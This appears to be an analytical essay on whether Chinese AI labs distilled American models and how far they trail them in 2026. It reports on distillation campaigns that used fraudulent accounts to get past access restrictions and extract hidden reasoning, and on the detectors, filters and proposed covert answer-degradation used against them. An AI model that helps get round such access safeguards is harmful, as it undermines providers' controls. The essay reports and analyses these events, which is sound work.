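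The accusations became more specific in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave counts for three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | What the company wanted |
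|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grades for other answers, harmless versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts but didn't say how many each company had used, except that Moonshot had used hundreds. DeepSeek's share of the accounts is therefore unknown, and its share of the exchanges was tiny. Two months later, Michael Horowitz nonetheless attributed all 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

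Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. It matched technical details of the requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

These claims are much more precise than OpenAI's "indications", but outsiders can't check them without Anthropic's records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies it accused, and it campaigns for export controls. None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the story.

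### Washington's version

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote in a memo that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". The State Department then sent a worldwide cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

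In July the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI president Greg Brockman wouldn't confirm that Moonshot had distilled American models. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang called Chinese open models "excellent" and wanted American firms to be free to use them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

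On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the most detailed official accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (now Z.AI). The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said the campaigns had run since at least late 2024 and had taken billions of tokens.

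According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek had trained V3 and R1 on the outputs of a list of American models. But four models on the list, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1. Of the listed models, only the GPT-4 variants could have contributed to the DeepSeek models that unsettled the market in January 2025. The list would make more sense if the agencies also meant later versions, such as V3.2.

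The agencies also called V3's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had never claimed to include the cost of data, and buying the outputs would not have cost much. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1-preview, ten billion tokens would have cost $600,000, about a tenth of the reported sum. The complaint makes more sense if "true cost" means what American labs spent to build the models that produced the outputs.

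The agencies wrote of Beijing's role only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to "self-reliance", according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials, speaking privately at a meeting in Chengdu in July, had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

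Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models comes from their own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. These papers show that the practice was normal and fairly open, but they don't show that it explains the quality of China's best models.

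The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes an outside test of reasoning in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 closely resembled two American models, while a DeepSeek model did not resemble the one Claude model named in the comparison. The researchers warned that the test "cannot causally establish distillation". The result fits Anthropic's counts, in which Moonshot was a much heavier user than DeepSeek.

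DeepSeek may since have become more dependent on other companies' models. In October 2026, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and none of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

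### How one model's answers teach another

Distillation usually works like training a base model, except that a stronger model, the "teacher", writes the text. Suppose the question is again the sum of the multiples of 3 below 20, and the teacher writes "3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 + 18 = 63". The weaker model, the "student", predicts each token from the ones before it. Its error on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the teacher's token. If it gave "18" a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this error, which falls to 0.11 when the probability reaches 0.9.

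The student therefore gets a correction at every token, while R1-Zero got one correctness score per answer and learned nothing from questions it always got wrong. A weak model can still learn from a written solution to a problem it would almost never solve by itself.

This also explains why distillers want the reasoning as well as the answer. A model trained only on the answer "63" would learn little about how to add up the multiples of some other number. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reported that Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for this purpose.

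DeepSeek tested the method on its own models. It took the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1's training and used them to train Qwen models of several sizes. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Maths problems (MATH) | PhD-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
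| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability, although R1 has about 21 times as many parameters (671 billion in total). The smallest kept most of R1's score on the easier maths problems but barely a third of it on competition maths. Its science score is even weaker than it looks, because guessing on the test's four-option questions would get about 25%.

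Even so, the smallest student's 28.9% on competition maths beats the 9.3% that GPT-4o scored in DeepSeek's tests of V3. GPT-4o was far ahead in science, with 49.9%. Distillation can make a very small model good at one kind of problem without making it good in general.

Small students probably lose more partly because they have less room to store facts, and a good method of reasoning doesn't help a model that lacks the chemistry a problem requires. They probably also make more mistakes, which add up over a long solution. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes all 50 correctly 61% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 22%. This may be why the scores fell much faster on competition maths than on the easier problems.

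DeepSeek had advantages that a lab copying a foreign model would lack. It could see R1's full reasoning, and it had checked most of the answers before using them.

The experiment also helps show how large Anthropic's counts are. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. It also cites a guess by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, that each exchange with Claude might have contained 10,000 tokens. On that guess, DeepSeek got 1.5 billion tokens from Claude and MiniMax got 130 billion. Lambert thought that 100 billion could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. DeepSeek's 1.5 billion could have helped with particular skills, but it seems unlikely to account for a whole frontier model. These figures exclude anything DeepSeek took from OpenAI or Google, and anything Anthropic failed to detect.

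### Three ways to make up for a tenth of the chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could still compete with them. It considered three ways to do so: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and learning from their models' outputs. Only the first could put the lab ahead, though the other two might bring it close enough to overtake the leaders later. A method helps the lab catch up only if it benefits the lab more than the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, the tenfold difference remains.

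Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs invent faster, partly because they can't run as many experiments. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying methods helps more, as the rush of reasoning models after o1 showed. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the idea within two weeks of o1's announcement. But American labs can copy DeepSeek's methods too. Followers also still have to do their own research, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Epoch AI says economists seem to think spillovers between firms matter a great deal, but it doubts that they are large enough to offset a tenfold difference in computing power. It cites a study in which a 10% rise in research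 spending by other firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%.

Learning from outputs is the most promising of the three because it favors followers the most: the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that it shrinks a tenfold disadvantage by a factor of several without closing it. If "several" means three to five, the follower would still have a twofold to threefold disadvantage. Liang reportedly put DeepSeek's shortage at twentyfold, which the same reduction would bring down to between fourfold and sevenfold.

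Epoch AI calls its own evidence "patchy" and "shoddy". In the Qwen experiment, distillation cut the training compute needed several-fold on the science test but a hundredfold or more on the maths test, so the estimated saving depends heavily on the test. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation alone may have saved less than this.

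The third piece of evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only 56% of the time, but the mini models do clearly worse on some tests, especially ones that require a lot of knowledge.

The savings in these examples are in different units (tokens in one case, parameters in another), and nobody has a reliable way to convert them into computing power. All three examples also involve models that learned mainly from public questions or from a teacher model in the same company. The estimate is a reasonable guess at the size of the effect, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

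Lambert argues that imitation also falls short for models that have to act over many steps, such as those that write and test software, because they need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts. The student has to recover from mistakes the teacher would never have made, so the teacher's transcripts don't show how to do it. A lab that imitates another's model therefore still needs chips, engineers and practice tasks.

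### Close behind, but dependent

All this supports the fast-follower account. When a leader sells its model's answers, it also sells material that a rival can train on. In January 2025, Mint quoted the venture capitalist Mike Volpi asking whether it was worth being on the cutting edge "if it costs eight times as much as the fast follower". CNAS (2026) concluded in June that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower".

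But a student mostly learns what its teacher can already do. It may do slightly better by learning from the best answers of several teachers. To get well ahead, it has to learn something new through its own training, where the lab with more chips has the advantage. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Astra on one programming test. No outsider had confirmed the result, and one test would not be enough to show that a student had overtaken its teacher.

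Anthropic goes further, arguing that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed, when this progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It adds that distilling on a large scale also takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. The argument is partly right, because a Chinese model that needed Claude's answers is poor evidence that ingenuity can replace chips. But if distillation lets a lab reach the same level with several times less computing power, each chip that gets past the controls is more useful, and the controls delay Chinese labs less. Anthropic's own figures also make its argument weaker for DeepSeek, the company that started the debate, than for MiniMax.

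The lead-based account is more plausible when the leader keeps its best model to itself. In Kokotajlo's toy model, the leader stays ahead by hoarding discoveries, but a company that sells access to its model reveals some of its discoveries with every answer. If the company instead used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, rivals would have no outputs to distil. It would also lose the income from selling that model, which helps pay for the next one.

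### The defences of 2026

Besides hiding its models' raw reasoning, OpenAI used software and human reviewers to spot customers trying to extract it or generate training data in bulk. It described these checks in its February 2026 letter to Congress, according to Semafor. Anthropic built similar detectors, checked new accounts more strictly and shared what it found with other companies.

This didn't stop the campaigns. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a July campaign involving more than 15,000 users. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and said it had blocked the accounts by 28 July. The campaign aimed to extract hidden reasoning, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026).

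Anthropic announced stronger measures on 12 October. It restricted how Claude's reasoning could move between accounts, added a filter to block attempts to extract that reasoning, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that distillers were collecting 90–99% less data. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company said the filter wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of legitimate use. The company also admitted to turning away significant revenue.

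A reduction of that size could matter a lot or fairly little. If MiniMax's estimated 130 billion tokens fell by 90%, it would still have 13 billion, more than three times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. If they fell by 99%, it would have 1.3 billion, about a third of what DeepSeek used. The figure also comes from Anthropic, which can't directly count extraction it doesn't detect.

In September, the three agencies recommended the more drastic step of giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. Less detailed reasoning would make poorer training data, and the distiller might not realise it should look for another source. But a customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and never learn why.

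The surest defence, while it lasts, is to restrict release, either by selling the strongest model only to vetted customers or by keeping it for internal use. But OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, and DeepSeek launched its upgraded V4.1-Flash on 17 October. If The Information's report is right, Astra's outputs were helping to train a competitor within about six weeks. Secrecy about o1's reasoning had given OpenAI about four months before DeepSeek released R1. The comparison is loose, because R1 reproduced a new kind of model while V4.1-Flash was an upgrade.

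One company's defences may also just send distillers to another company's models. The White House's April memo proposed letting American companies coordinate their defences, and officials have threatened sanctions, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* and Reuters. Lawfare expects government efforts to have little effect on the resellers who sell access to Claude in China, because the trade is sophisticated and profitable. Not all American companies want a crackdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called distillation an important principle of open-source AI and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

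There are some signs that Chinese progress slowed in late 2026. Tom's Hardware wrote that China's lag, then three to six months, could grow to as many as nine, and cited a report that DeepSeek was struggling with the new barriers to distillation. But the rule against renting large numbers of chips abroad came in the same few weeks, and American labs were also releasing stronger models.

Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already late when the rental rule had barely taken effect, which is a small clue that losing access to American outputs mattered more than the rule. The Reuters source partly blamed the new defences for the delay, and Anthropic had named Zhipu as a lab that tried to distil Claude for its previous model, GLM-5.3. The loss of distillation is therefore a plausible cause, although a single late model could have many others. DeepSeek's next releases should be more informative, because it has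 its own chips in China and so has less to lose from the rental rule. If it also falls behind, the loss of American outputs becomes a more likely explanation.

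## DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and the measured gap with American models

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. People have argued since then over whether Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American ones, kept it steady or fallen further behind. Published estimates of their lag in 2026 range from under two months to about nine, sometimes for the same model. The estimates differ mostly because they rely on different tests.

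### The models of 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it that month. CAISI (2026) noted that, in DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, compared with $2.19 for R1. On five of seven tests, V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

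Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice the size of V4. Taboga reports that K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It generated only about 33 tokens a second, less than half the speed of either model. Moonshot also charged over four times as much for K3's output as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro's, so K3 was not the bargain that R1 had been.

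DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash followed in September. It ranked sixth on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, the highest rank for a Chinese model since R1, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

These models could do more paid work than R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) exaggerate when they claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They think K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can handle many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. A developer can stay the same number of months behind the leaders and still produce far more useful models.

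### Putting many tests on one scale

A model can be ahead in maths and behind in programming, so evaluators combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. CAISI uses a simple version of the same idea for individual tasks. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. A model one unit more capable has a 73% chance, and a model two units more capable has an 88% chance.

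The formula shows why easy tests make a follower look close. If the leader is two units ahead in capability, it succeeds 88% of the time on a task that the follower solves half the time, a difference of 38 percentage points. On a task that the follower solves 95% of the time, the leader succeeds 99% of the time, a difference of only four points, even though it is still two units ahead.

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher on its index than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Chinese developers therefore did much of their catching up before DeepSeek became widely known outside the field. Every model at the frontier of the index during the period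 measured was American.

A later Epoch AI analysis found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American leaders were closed, so this roughly compares the two countries.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about two months behind the Americans. CAISI concluded that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

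| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, held out) | 46 | 63 | 79 | 33 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, held out) | 44 | 60 | 78 | 34 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 | 39 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 | 7 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 6 |
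| Harder science (FrontierScience) | 74 | 72 | 79 | 5 |
| Competition maths (SMT 2025) | 96 | 94 | 99 | 3 |
| Competition maths (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

On CAISI's overall scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

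V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one public maths competition and fell far behind on both held-out tests. DeepSeek may have tuned it to the public questions, but the maths tests were also nearly saturated, which would have hidden a real difference. FrontierScience is more informative, because its questions are public and GPT-5.5 still got about a fifth of them wrong. V4 Pro did well on it, which could mean that DeepSeek had tuned the model or that V4 Pro was good at science. The hacking challenges also came from a public platform, yet V4 Pro did badly on them, so the questions being public can't explain the whole pattern.

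CAISI's eight months is still the more believable figure. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to its tests in advance. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA, so it probably set the model up correctly. In July, CAISI found a similar discrepancy with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Zhipu had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test the model could not have seen.

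### Evaluators with something at stake

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. When CAISI first tested DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The results were less dramatic. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1, and a comparable American model cost 35% less to use on average.

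The German technology site The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. It read CAISI's May 2026 report as showing a widening gap and pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one. Part of this dispute may come from measuring the gap in months or in scores. CAISI wrote that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag. If American models start to improve faster, the same lag produces a bigger difference in scores.

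CAISI does publish results that favour Chinese models. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American equivalent, the reverse of its finding in 2025. In December 2025 it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on a maths competition, 93.1 to 91.8, though it judged the model weaker at hacking and software tasks.

A national interest could more easily affect the choice of what to measure. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields. In the V4 Pro evaluation, hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each, and V4 Pro was far behind on both. Three of the nine tests covered maths, where V4 Pro almost matched the leaders, but together they counted only as much as the hacking test. A government has good reasons to care about hacking, but an office choosing a model to write spreadsheets would weight the tests differently and find a smaller gap.

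A model's score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. DeepSeek reported a score of 49.2 for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI got 25.4. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than those reported by others, probably because of differences in the instructions, software tools and token limits it gives the models. Comparing CAISI's scores for two models is therefore safer than comparing CAISI's score for one with a company's score for another.

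Britain has less to gain than the United States from exaggerating America's lead. In July 2026, after testing V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. In its internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so UK AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed. The July estimate includes Epoch AI's average of four months but falls just short of CAISI's eight. Around the end of 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had used other organisations' data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind in general.

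The British and American institutes tested K3 together a week after its release. They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained complete control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the best American models in six or seven.

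The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore places K3 well below the American leaders, though above GLM-5.2. This is consistent with a lag of four to seven months, because American models were improving at hacking so quickly that a few months made a large difference. The institutes had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers of those models would have got less help with an attack. K3's safeguards stopped none of the tests.

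### Gaps of 3%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gave the gap as 2.7% and called it "effectively closed", a phrase quoted by Tech Jacks Solutions. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. These ratings come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. As in chess, a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a difference of 39 points, the chance that people prefer the American answer is

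1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556,

or about 56%.

The 2.7% gap is 39 divided by 1,464, and it means very little because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If the organisers subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the two models would have 503 and 464. People would still prefer the American answer 56% of the time, but the gap would be 8.4%. Adding 1,000 points instead would make it 1.6%.

The 56% shows that voters found the two models' answers nearly as good. But many people ask questions that both models can answer, so their votes depend partly on style. CAISI's scale converts points to odds in almost the same way. V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 on that scale because CAISI included many tasks that V4 Pro couldn't do.

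Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, reported another gap of 3% on 5 October. It compared V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 on LiveBench with the 83.4 of Anthropic's best model, according to The Straits Times. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year and about 9% in May. A score of zero on LiveBench means no points, so a percentage gap makes more sense there than in Stanford's comparison. Near the top of a test, however, comparing the points lost is more useful. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's. Only three of the 15 best models on LiveBench were Chinese.

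By late November, a different index showed a much larger gap. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, or 28% less. Fable 5.2 was newer than the models Bloomberg had compared, and Artificial Analysis had made its index harder. The original K3 had scored 57 in July, before the index was revised, so K3.1 Pro's lower score is not evidence of a decline.

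Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published in November 2026, gave the highest recent estimate of the lag, up to nine months. It started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and said the lag would reach nine if the new defences against distillation slowed Chinese labs further. It gave no calculation for the nine-month figure, which is better treated as a guess about 2027 than as a measurement.

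### Tuned models and hidden ones

The blogger gleech looked for signs of tuning by comparing models' scores on the AIME maths exams of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 questions were new to most of the models, and human contestants found them slightly easier. Chinese models' scores fell by 21% on average, and Western models' by 10%. If nationality made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. Two other testing groups found smaller gaps, of 19.4% against 15.6% and 11.2% against 10.8%.

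Individual models varied far more than the averages. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2% of its score, while GPT-4o lost 60% of a score that was already very low. Gleech still guessed that Chinese models were about 12 months behind, a much larger gap than the exam results alone can support.

American labs prepare for tests too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes subtle tuning to benchmarks as standard at a remarkable number of labs, many of which buy training data for the tests where they trail. If all labs do this equally, public test scores overstate every model's ability but still give some indication of how the models rank. Held-out tests matter most if one side tunes more than the other.

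A company can also make its model look better by choosing which results to publish. On Moonshot's 35 tests, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the tests covered images or agent tasks, and none covered hacking or advanced maths. In early results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

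Scaling01 estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was good at both. The Epoch estimate used a score that scaling01 calculated from the first available results. Both estimates may be accurate for the abilities they measure, but the Epoch index covers a wider range.

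A similar disagreement had surrounded GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* said Chinese labs were staying within three months of the top American models and described GLM-5 as aimed at Opus 4.5. In Epoch AI's later table, GLM-5 scored 146.6 and Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. OpenAI's o3 had reached GLM-5's level in April 2025, ten months before GLM-5 came out.

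All these estimates count from public releases, so they leave out any time that an American lab spends using a model privately. Anthropic's staff had a version of its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it for selected customers. Scaling01 estimated the model's Epoch score at 161, compared with 155.5 for K3. Including Mythos leaves K3's lag at about five months, because American models less capable than Mythos had already passed K3's level by March. But it changes the estimate of how long China will take to match the best American model. Scaling01's trend line has Chinese models reaching 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos's announcement.

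American labs may be holding back more than Chinese labs, which have mostly released their best models quickly. Scaling01 also thinks American labs' longer safety testing could add another month to the true lag.

### The lag since R1

The Epoch index is the best single measure of the lag over time, because it covers the whole period and combines many tests. The lag for each Chinese model below is counted from the first American model that scored at least as high.

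| Chinese model | Score | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | 139.3 | o1-preview, September 2024 (inferred) | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 155.5 (scaling01's estimate) | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.3 months |
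| GLM-5.3, summer 2026 | Not given | Not given | 6–7 months |

The first row is an inference from Epoch AI's finding that the lag was never under four months. American models from before o1-preview scored only about 130, so o1-preview must be the model that had reached R1's level. The last row comes from an Epoch AI report, described by Tom's Hardware, that compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware thought the gap had probably grown since, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

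On these figures, the lag stopped shrinking after R1 and grew during 2025. It shrank in the first half of 2026 and may have grown again later that year, but it never returned to the 14 months of early 2024.

The rise and fall within that range are much less certain. Epoch AI's first table gave V3.2 a score of 144.6, more than two points below o3. A later table gave it 146.5, less than one point below. Epoch AI treats models within a point of each other as equal, so by the later score V3.2 had matched o3 and had been behind only since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. That would cut its lag from 7.5 months to under four, without any change to either model. This sensitivity to small score changes may also help explain why Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in 2026 is only four months, slightly below the individual lags in the table.

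The lag also grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. V3.2's lag, for example, had grown from 7.5 months to 8.5 by the end of December 2025. Journalists using the same index could therefore report that China was catching up or falling behind, depending on whether they measured the gap just after a Chinese release or an American one.

In December 2024, shortly before V3, The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* (2024) reported that some people believed Chinese companies could overtake the American leaders. Two years later, none had done so on Epoch AI's index. scaling01 extended the trends as of July 2026 and projected that China would overtake the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's. K3's good result influenced the 2027 projection, which looks less likely after K3.1 Pro's lower scores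 in November.

### Amodei's crossover and the effect of the controls

Amodei had expected that the "crossover point" that made R1 cheap would pass quickly as the leading companies spent more on reinforcement learning. They seem to have done so. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that later training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Because these companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power, 55% would be far more than the hundreds of millions Amodei had mentioned.

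At the end of 2025, CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese companies at their country's frontier, and over the next year Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all came within about eight months of the best American models. They also used much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a tenth of its speculative figure of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after it came out.

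Amodei's prediction had therefore mostly failed by the summer of 2026. In his favour, the lag on the Epoch index was usually somewhat longer than R1's four months, and V4 Pro did worst on the tests that were hardest to tune for. But he had predicted that easy catching up would "rapidly cease", and a lag of five months instead of four is a small change. He could still be right that reaching the frontier independently had become expensive, because distillation may have helped the followers keep up.

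Paul Scharre had forecast by May 2024 that the gap was "likely to widen over time" without advanced chips, but this forecast also lacked support until late 2026. The lag had recently been 14 months when he made it, and was about five months when K3 came out. The controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese labs might have closed the gap altogether without them. By the end of 2026 the lag seemed to be growing, which gave a better case to supporters of the controls who had expected them to work slowly.

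Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that its model training would slow and updates would be late, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. With GLM-5.5 delayed, Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with a quarter as many parameters. Zhipu claimed that a new design made the model as good as those three or four times its size, The Business Times reported. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the defences against distillation would mostly affect smaller updates like this one, while the limits on renting chips would affect the next flagships. If he is right, the full effect of the rental rule won't be measurable until 2027.

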